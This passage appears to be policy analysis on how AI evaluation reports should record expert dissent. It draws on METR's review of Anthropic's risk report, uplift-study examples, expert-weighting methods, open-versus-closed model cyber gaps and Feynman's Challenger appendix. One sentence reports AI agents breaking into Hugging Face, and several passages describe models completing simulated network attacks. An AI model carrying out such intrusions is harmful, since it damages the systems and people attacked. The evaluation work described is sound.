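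Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed this in the system card, a document about the model's capabilities and safety, but wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, objected in its review of the report that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. By the end, 15 employees had put the chance below 50%, and one had never directly answered.

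METR also published an updated review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct this. In it, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator rates five claims separately on three questions:

| Anthropic's claim | Does the reasoning support it? | Is the evidence clearly explained? | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
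| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| Anthropic will need fuller risk reports if it becomes less confident about the model's limits | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

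METR agrees with Anthropic's main conclusion but thinks the evidence in the risk report isn't enough to establish it. For example, the lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "below 50%", which is a much weaker claim than "very low". METR agrees mostly because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A reader who saw only "METR agrees" would think better of Anthropic's argument than METR does, while one who saw only "significant issues" might think METR had rejected the conclusion.

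The review also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it affects the main conclusion. These grades are helpful, but they depend partly on evidence that isn't in Anthropic's report. METR writes that without this outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the same flaws critical. An entry would be clearer if it recorded separately whether an objection invalidates the report's argument and whether it makes the conclusion less likely to be true.

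METR acknowledges that its independence was limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though Anthropic neither did so nor redacted anything. METR wants future companies to be able to redact sensitive information but not to veto a whole review. A government evaluator should insist on those terms from the start. It could also follow METR in publishing both versions and recommending the original, so that a correction doesn't erase the objection that led to it.

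### What official guidance asks for

American guidance on AI tests has concentrated on methods and statistics. When NIST announced AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks, in January 2026, it listed six topics for comment, and disagreement among experts wasn't one of them. It didn't plan to publish the comments, though it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. There may therefore be no public record of an expert's objections to the draft. According to NIST, another document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators' statistics are more valid if they explicitly choose a model for analysing their results. Critics could then at least see which assumptions they could dispute.

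The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, built on AI 800-2 in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The network asks evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgement, which should expose some measurement errors. But the guide does not cover the interpretation of results, which is the subject of many disputes.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators help readers interpret results by reporting confidence intervals, limitations and conflicts of interest. For example, if a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the evaluator should add that its score on similar questions would probably be between 74% and 89%. This is good advice, but an evaluator could follow all of it without mentioning that half of its reviewers had rejected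 the finding.

NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, is still open for comment and may be the easiest place to add such a rule. Uplift studies probably provoke more disputes over interpretation than most tests. For example, to keep a study safe, researchers may have to ask volunteers to make a harmless substitute for a pathogen, and experts can disagree about how well the substitute represents the real thing. A study that lasts a few days may also miss what a beginner could learn in months. The international guide excludes uplift studies, and STREAM covers them only in a preliminary appendix.

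### One finding written three ways

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a chatbot helps beginners with a laboratory procedure. The evaluator gives 200 people the chatbot and lets another 200 use only a search engine. In the chatbot group, 70 people (35%) produce a sample that the scorers pass, compared with 40 (20%) in the search group. The evaluator concludes that the chatbot needs stronger safeguards. A virologist who has seen some of the samples thinks the scorers were too lenient.

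The evaluator could leave the objection out:

> Access to the chatbot raised the share of beginners who completed the procedure from 20% to 35%.

It could add a tag:

> Access to the chatbot raised the share of beginners who completed the procedure from 20% to 35% (disputed).

Or it could print the finding with a full entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "Access to the chatbot raised the share of beginners who completed the procedure from 20% to 35%." |
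| Object of the dispute | The measurement. The scorers passed samples that a working laboratory would throw out. |
| Who objects, and their interests | A university virologist with 12 years of laboratory experience, who did paid consulting for the chatbot's developer in 2025. |
| How many experts examined the point | Six outside experts read the draft. Three checked the scoring, of whom two accepted it and one rejected it. |
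| Grounds | The virologist re-examined 20 randomly chosen passes from each group and would have failed 8 from the chatbot group and 5 from the search group for contamination. |
| Evaluator's reply | The evaluator set the pass mark before the trial, and the scorers didn't know which group a sample came from. Light contamination is acceptable because a beginner could remove it with one more step. |
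| Effect on the main conclusion | If the virologist is right, the shares fall to about 21% and 15%, a gap that could easily be chance in a trial of this size. The case for stronger safeguards would then depend on the evaluator's other tests. |
| What would settle it | Three virologists, whom both sides choose together, rescore all 110 passes without knowing the groups. |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or the release of a new version of the chatbot if that comes sooner. |

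A minister who reads only the bare sentence has no reason to hesitate. Adding the tag gives the minister a reason but doesn't show how seriously to take it. The full entry shows the minister that someone could probably resolve the dispute with fairly little effort, and that temporary safeguards can stay in place until then.

The entry also lets other experts check the objection. A statistician might point out that, with only 40 samples, the difference between 8 failures and 5 could be due to chance. If the true failure rate were about a third in both groups, the corrected shares would be roughly 24% and 14%, and the chatbot would still have made a clear difference. This possibility is a good reason to rescore all the passes before changing the finding.

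Few ministers will read the whole table, so the summary needs a shorter version. It could say that one of the three experts who checked the scoring rejects it, and that the chatbot's effect might disappear if that expert is right.

### Choices in filling in the fields

The entry should quote the disputed sentence because critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the one in the report. Each entry should cover a dispute about a single step in the reasoning. If a virologist disputes how the samples were scored and also thinks that success in a teaching laboratory is weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon, the second objection is about extrapolation. It needs its own entry, since rescoring the samples wouldn't affect it.

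The entry should count only the experts who checked the scoring, though evaluators will probably be tempted to count everyone who read the draft. Three of the six readers never checked the scoring, so their silence isn't agreement, and reporting the virologist's dissent as "one of six" instead of "one of three" would make the virologist look more isolated. The count should come before the two sides' reasons, to reduce the risk of false balance.

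The objector should write the grounds for the objection, and the evaluator should write the reply. Both should have the same word limit, perhaps 60 words, with a link to anything longer. The limit prevents a company's lawyers from filling pages, and having objectors write their own grounds prevents the evaluator from weakening an objection while summarising it. Employees who object may need to stay anonymous, but the entry can still give their expertise and financial interests.

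How to settle a dispute depends on what it is about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways for outsiders to check a company's safety work. They can rerun the tests, which suits disputes over measurement. They can review whether a test measures what it is supposed to, which suits disputes over interpretation. They can also examine the whole chain of reasoning from the results to the conclusion. If the dispute is over whether a risk is acceptable, the entry should instead name the person or body that has to decide.

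### Objections from companies

A company that dislikes a report could object to every finding and hope that readers stop trusting the whole document. The "exact claim" field offers some protection, because an objection counts as a dispute only if it contradicts the claim. For example, OpenAI's count of faulty ChatGPT answers didn't contradict GAO's finding that the chatbots could help plan an attack, so GAO could print the count as a comment without marking the finding as disputed.

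The company should also have to share the evidence behind its objection. Companies often control that evidence, as Anthropic did with its survey. METR saw no sign that Anthropic strongly pressured the five employees when following up with them, but METR had only summaries of those conversations. If a company won't hand over the records, the entry should record the refusal under the grounds for the objection.

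These rules would make it harder to exclude a company's correct objection. A developer may be the first to notice that an evaluator has tested the wrong version of a model, and the evaluator can't easily ignore the mistake once the objection is printed.

### Manufactured doubt

Companies can also pay other people to object. McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used flawed research and selective funding of sympathetic scientists to promote smoking as safe. The industry would have welcomed "disputed" entries, because it could have found a qualified scientist to reject almost any finding about smoking.

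In two of their other examples, by contrast, the public saw too little dispute because companies hid the evidence that would have prompted it. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Rules strict enough to exclude every scientist with industry money might also exclude an engineer at a car company who knows that a test is rigged.

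In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that dissent which misleads the public can do harm, but argue that nobody has found a reliable way to separate it from legitimate dissent. Motives are hard to establish, and someone with a bad motive can still be right. A test based on a field's accepted standards can exclude people who have good reasons to challenge those standards. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also warn that efforts to silence or discredit dissenters can damage trust in science, and argue that many policy disputes are really about values.

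This is a strong argument against asking an evaluator to decide who is sincere. But an evaluator has limited space and still needs some rule for choosing which objections to print. A rule based on the content of the objection seems safer than one based on the objector's motives.

The field for what would settle the dispute is particularly useful against people who manufacture doubt, who can call for more research indefinitely as long as they never have to say how much would be enough. Naming a result in advance commits an objector to it. If the objector can't name one, the entry can record that and leave readers to judge. STREAM's criterion 6(ii) similarly requires companies to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusions, so it seems fair to ask the same of their critics.

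A rich industry could still commission a study designed to produce the result it had named. To prevent this, both sides in the chatbot example choose the virologists together.

### When an objection deserves an entry

One qualified objector is enough to make a claim disputed, but not every dispute needs a table beside the finding. If a report had 60 findings and each carried a 200-word entry, the entries would total 12,000 words. Readers would skip them, including the two or three that mattered.

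A reasonable threshold would have three conditions:

- The objector has expertise in the step being disputed.
- The objector has examined the evidence or identified a specific error that someone else can check.
- If the objection is right, the finding changes by more than its stated margin of error, or a main conclusion loses support.

The virologist meets all three conditions. A statistician who argues that 35% should be 34%, because two people left the trial early, meets only the first two. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of objectors, because requiring two would have excluded the virologist.

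Objections that don't meet the bar for marking a finding as disputed can go in an annex, with a line for each and a reference from the finding. Leaving them out would make unmarked findings look more settled than they are. For the same reason, the report should state how many outside experts examined each finding, even if the number is zero, as it may be for many findings.

The evaluator also shouldn't be the only judge of which objections to its own work meet the threshold. A small institute could ask two or three outside reviewers to decide, much as the IPCC uses review editors. The reviewers would sometimes decide wrongly, but an objector who disagreed with their decision could point to the line in the annex.

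### Labels that outsiders add

When a report doesn't label its own findings, other people may. A small online tracker of AI governance gives a status to each of eight risk findings from the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. It labels the finding on crime and fraud "established" and five others, including those on cyberattacks and jobs, "emerging". It labels the remaining two, on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control, "uncertain".

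A busy official might find this list useful, but its tags are hard to interpret. The page doesn't include criteria for them or the names of the people who chose them. "Emerging", for example, could mean that the risk is growing or that the evidence for it is growing.

None of the tags records disagreement either. The finding on jobs is tagged "emerging", although economists disagree substantially about how many jobs AI will displace in the long run, according to the tracker's description. That finding also includes a claim that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment. Experts could accept this claim while disagreeing about the long run, so a single tag can't describe both. The "established" finding has a similar problem, because systematic data on how common and severe these crimes are remains limited, according to the description.

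The tags have no dates, which matters because the field changes fast. According to the description of loss of control, current systems lack the capabilities to pose the full risk. A reader can't tell whether the person who chose "uncertain" took into account the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, or chose the tag earlier and never revisited it.

### Closing an old entry

A review date only helps if someone has to act on it. When the date arrives, the evaluator should publish a decision to accept the objection and correct the finding, reject the objection and explain why, or keep the dispute open until a new date. The evaluator can also close the entry if a new model has made the question irrelevant.

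Some evaluators will miss the date for updating an entry, especially if they have lost staff or stopped publishing. So the entry should warn readers, for example, not to rely on it after 1 March 2027 without checking for an update. People who copy the finding into a briefing should copy the date too.

Closed entries should stay online beside the original finding, so that a minister who relied on an earlier version can find out what changed. Over several years, the entries would also show how often objections to AI assessments turned out to be right, and whether companies' objections were right more often than those from independent experts.

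## How much should one expert's objection count against the main conclusion?

A full entry tells a minister who rejects a finding and why. The minister still has to decide how far the objection should lower confidence in the main conclusion, usually without being able to follow the technical argument. Five steps help, in this order:

1. Find the premise that the objection attacks.
2. Ask whether the main conclusion survives without that premise.
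3. Check whether anyone can test the objection.
4. Consider the objector's expertise, interests and record.
5. Find out how many other people examined the same point, and what they concluded.

Steps 1 to 3 often settle how much an objection should count, and they require only the report and the objection. People tend to start instead with how eminent the objector is or how many experts are on the other side, though these questions come last.

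### The premise and the test

How much an objection to one premise weakens the conclusion depends on how the argument combines its premises. Suppose an argument needs all three of its premises to be true, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true. The probability that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. An objection that lowers one premise to 50% reduces that probability to about 41%.

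Now suppose an evaluator has three separate lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough to support the main conclusion. Each has only a 60% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Throwing one out lowers this to 84%. So the same objection can defeat one report's conclusion and only slightly weaken another's. Evaluators rarely explain which kind of argument they are making, so a minister's staff may have to ask.

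If someone can test the objection before the decision is due, they should, because the result will be better evidence than anyone's opinion of the objector. Sometimes the objector has already tested it. Suppose a reviewer shows that the scoring software counts blank answers as passes, and anyone can rerun it to check. It no longer matters that 29 other reviewers accepted the score. Their acceptance counted as evidence only because they might have caught such an error, and they missed it.

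A demonstrated error therefore outweighs any number of experts, but only on the premise it concerns. The minister still has to ask whether the conclusion depends on that premise. AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, did have a configuration error, but the error left the comparison between newer and older models more or less intact.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Many objections can't be tested in time. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts whose claims the novice can't judge directly: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

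Even if novices can't follow an argument between two experts, they may notice that one answers each of the other's points and gets no answer back. That is indirect evidence in the first expert's favour. Goldman is wary of this evidence because a quick and polished speaker can look like the better expert. It is a bit safer to use with a written entry, where a minister can see whether the evaluator's reply addresses the virologist's complaint about contaminated samples or changes the subject.

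An objector's interest in the outcome should count more heavily against an objection that nobody can test. If OpenAI says an evaluator used the wrong version of its model, someone can check the logs, and OpenAI's motives don't matter much. But if OpenAI says the test "doesn't reflect real use", a minister has little to go on except trust, and the company's interest in the result is a good reason to trust it less. The same applies to an outside expert the company has paid.

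Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that even a novice who can't judge an expert's current claims can judge some past ones, because some claims become easy to check. For example, a novice can't tell whether an astronomer has calculated the date of the next eclipse correctly, but can find out by looking at the sky on that day.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

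In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described his system for scoring experts on their track records. Alongside the questions being assessed, the analyst asks each expert roughly ten questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. There should be a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

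The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Calibration measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. With ten questions, about one true answer should fall outside the expert's ranges. If six do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about one time in 7,000. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor.

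In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies. The weighted average beat a simple average of the experts in all but one study when it was scored on the same questions used to set the weights. Reusing the questions isn't a fair test, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored both averages on the rest. The weighted average still did better on calibration and information combined in 26 of the 33 studies. A result like that would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

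The advantage of weighting experts by performance came from narrower ranges, however, and on the held-back questions the weighted averages were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple ones. Cooke was also testing his own method, and an earlier check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen found no clear benefit on new questions. Weighting by performance probably helps, but a simple average is a respectable alternative. Perhaps more strikingly, about seven in ten of the experts in the 33 studies had calibration scores low enough for a statistician to reject their stated probabilities.

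An AI evaluator could try this with little extra work. Before releasing a model's scores on ten new tests, it could ask every reviewer to predict a range for each score, then publish how each reviewer did. If the virologist's ranges contained nine of the ten scores and most colleagues' ranges contained four, the virologist's objection would deserve more weight than a count of objectors would give it. This works only if the practice questions resemble the disputed one. Skill at predicting next month's scores might carry over to a claim about what a model can do. There is much less reason to think it carries over to forecasts about 2100, and it has no bearing on whether a risk is acceptable.

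### One objector among thirty

The last step is to do the arithmetic, which can go badly wrong. Suppose a minister is 80% confident in a conclusion before hearing from any reviewers. Each reviewer who checks it has a 5% chance of objecting if it is true, because reviewers make mistakes too, and only a 30% chance if it is false, because errors are often hard to spot.

An objection is then six times as likely if the conclusion is false (0.30 ÷ 0.05), so each objection divides the odds in the conclusion's favour by six. Silence is a little more likely if the conclusion is true (0.95 ÷ 0.70), so each silent reviewer multiplies those odds by about 1.36. The minister starts with odds of 4 to 1 in the conclusion's favour.

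If there are 30 independent reviewers and exactly one objects, the odds become 4 × 1.357²⁹ ÷ 6, or about 4,700 to 1, so the minister should be more than 99.9% confident in the conclusion. Confidence rises despite the objection because so few reviewers objected. If the conclusion were false, we would expect about nine objections, and the chance of exactly one would be 0.03%, compared with 34% if the conclusion were true.

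Now suppose the 30 reviewers work in three teams, and everyone in a team adopts the leader's view. There are then only three independent opinions, and one of them is an objection. The odds become 4 × 1.357² ÷ 6, or about 1.2 to 1, and confidence falls to 55%.

| Independent voices that checked the conclusion | Confidence after exactly one objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 7 | 81% |
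| 10 | 91% |
| 30 | more than 99.9% |

On these assumptions, it takes about six silent experts to offset one objection. Goldman makes the same point about a guru's followers. If they would repeat whatever the guru believes, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many there are.

The silence of reviewers who didn't check the disputed point also leaves the odds unchanged, because they would have kept quiet whether the conclusion was true or false. If 30 people read a draft but only three examined the scoring, the right row of the table is the one for three voices.

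A large majority can also be less reassuring than it sounds. If five of 30 independent reviewers object, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 52%, even though 25 accept it. Five is roughly midway between the one or two objectors the minister should expect if the conclusion is true and the nine to expect if it is false.

The figure of more than 99.9% is suspect because it assumes that reviewers are willing to object and that their judgments are independent. If they dislike making trouble and would object to a false conclusion only 10% of the time, one objector among 30 leaves the minister 91% confident in the conclusion. Reviewers might also share a blind spot. Suppose that, if the conclusion is false, there is a 10% chance that all the reviewers have been misled in the same way and behave as if it were true. One objector among 30 then leaves the minister 97.5% confident, and adding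 any number of silent reviewers would barely raise that figure.

All of these inputs are invented, so a minister shouldn't quote the outputs. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which facts to ask for. The result depends heavily on how many people checked the point, whether they reached their views separately, and whether they could object without repercussions. Most assessments contain none of this information.

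### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed AI models is a good test of the method because several groups have measured it, with results ranging from two to ten months. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

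AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a gap of five months. AISI also tested both models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

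That is where "4 to 7 months" comes from, but the range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyber tasks even when it came out. DeepSeek's model was therefore presumably more than seven months behind the best models on that test, although AISI's opening summary applies the range to both models.

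CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro too and put it about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school exams, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two scores, and a 400-point lead over another model means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve a task about 76% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

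DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only about two months. DeepSeek and CAISI mostly disagree about which tests to count. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks but lost by 44% to 60% on an unpublished test of software engineering. Anyone who chooses the benchmarks after seeing the scores can produce almost any gap. CAISI committed to its list in advance, while DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its report, and this is a good reason to prefer CAISI's figure whatever either side's motives.

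The two governments agree closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The research group Epoch AI reports that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, scored on Epoch's separate cyber index where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch therefore found open models further behind on cyber than in general, while CAISI found the reverse. The two groups tested different models at different times, and closed models had made an unusually large jump in cyber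 skills in April, which may explain part of the difference.

### Ihle's objection

Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher and former cosmologist, runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In *How far behind are open models* (2026), Ihle argues that open models are probably further behind on real-world tasks than any of the benchmarks show. If that is right, the estimate of four months is much too low.

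The post uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long an open model takes to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. The scores are usually spaced 5% apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The recent gap is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

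Ihle extends the argument to real-world tasks, reasoning that if open models do worse on questions their developers haven't seen, they should do even worse on work that doesn't resemble a benchmark. Large closed developers also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Ihle acknowledges that this is speculation and isn't based much on the post's data.

| Who measured | Open-weight models | What they tested | Gap |
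|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber; all subjects | 4 months; 6 months |
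| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Ihle | The best at the time | Public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |

None of the rows measures real-world work, so the disputed premise is an extrapolation that AISI never made. AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The objection applies instead to people who quote "four months" as the gap for everything.

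AISI's main conclusion, that defenders have only a short time to prepare, would still hold if the objection were right, because even ten months isn't long to secure a country's company networks. The objection would matter much more to a ministry that wanted to replace a closed model with a cheaper open one, because its plan depends on how the open model handles ordinary office work.

Researchers could test the objection fairly directly by collecting unpublished tasks from real workplaces, running open and closed models from the past year on them, and having professionals grade the results without knowing which model produced them. AISI's simulated networks are a small step in that direction, since they require long chains of actions rather than single answers. The gap between open and closed models was indeed larger on these networks than on short tasks, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence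 because it has far fewer networks.

It also matters whether an attacker needs one success or many. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did so. By that measure the gap is small. But on average Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate benchmark of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

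Ihle has relevant expertise, but running a private benchmark might also incline someone slightly towards the view that private benchmarks are the better guide. Ihle's track record is short. An earlier post, *is the gap between open and closed models growing*, reported that open models still hadn't caught up with o1-preview on WeirdML after 11 months. That fits the later argument, but it was an observation about the same benchmark, not a prediction that someone could score.

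CAISI's eight-month figure is partly independent support. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. This addresses one weakness Ihle admits, that outside companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly and make the gap look bigger. But CAISI and Ihle both used the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and the science test GPQA Diamond. Nearly all of Ihle's data also came from Epoch's public collection of benchmark results, which Epoch uses for its own index. The four-month and eight-to-ten-month figures therefore depend a good deal on how each analyst selected benchmarks and converted scores into months.

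The claim about real-world tasks still comes from roughly one expert, who calls it speculative. The argument is plausible and points in the same direction as the private benchmarks, so four months is probably too low for general use. But it doesn't justify any particular number in its place.

The trend is also disputed. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, whereas Ihle found that the overall gap had grown since January 2025. In June 2026, The Economist wrote in *China is having another AI moment* that America's lead over China may be at its smallest in over a year. That article compares countries, and some Chinese models are closed while some American ones are open. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, so "four months" and "seven months"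 can both be right.

### Feynman's appendix

The best-known lone statement in an official safety report is probably by the physicist Richard Feynman. He sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The commission found that a seal in a booster rocket had failed. Feynman accepted this but wrote a separate appendix, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, about how NASA had persuaded itself that the shuttle was safe. By his own account, he threatened to take his name off the report if the commission didn't print the appendix unchanged.

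NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. About 1 in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought it would be hard to get the failure rate below 1 in 100, even with great care.

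The appendix also rebutted an argument about the seals. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten up to a third of the way through one, and managers concluded that they had a safety factor of three. But the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. Any erosion was a sign of something NASA didn't understand, so managers couldn't use it to calculate a margin of safety.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and about 39% on the engineers' figure.

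Feynman would have done only moderately well on credentials, as a theoretical physicist with no career in rocketry. His appendix was valuable because anyone could check it. Although it appeared under his name alone, several people at NASA already held the same view. In his memoir, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down privately how likely an engine was to fail. The engineers' answers were between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, and the manager eventually gave 1 in 100,000.

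### Why remembered dissenters mislead

Famous dissenters are a poor guide to whether the next lone objector is right, because people mostly remember the ones whom events proved right. They remember Feynman because the space shuttle Challenger had exploded and his explanation was good. The engineers at the booster manufacturer who argued for a delay the night before the launch, because of the cold, are also famous because of the explosion. Hardly anyone remembers an engineer who wanted to postpone a launch that then went well. Similarly, the 2002 dissents on Iraq's weapons are famous because later findings supported them.

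Lone objectors can seem far more reliable than they are, because those who were right are more likely to become famous. Suppose 1,000 experts each raise a lone objection and only 50 are right. If 40% of those who were right become famous and 1% of those who were wrong do, the public will remember 20 objectors who were right and about ten who were wrong. About two thirds of the famous objectors would have been right, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

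Dissenters who are wrong become famous mostly when they do a lot of damage. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued from 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, invited Duesberg onto an advisory panel, and the government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) estimates that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

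Duesberg had much better credentials in virology than Feynman had in rocketry, so a government that went by eminence would have made the wrong choice. It would have done better to look for a way to test each objection. Duesberg blamed AIDS largely on drug use, including the early antiretroviral drug AZT, but by 2000 death rates from AIDS had fallen sharply in countries where patients took combinations of antiretroviral drugs.
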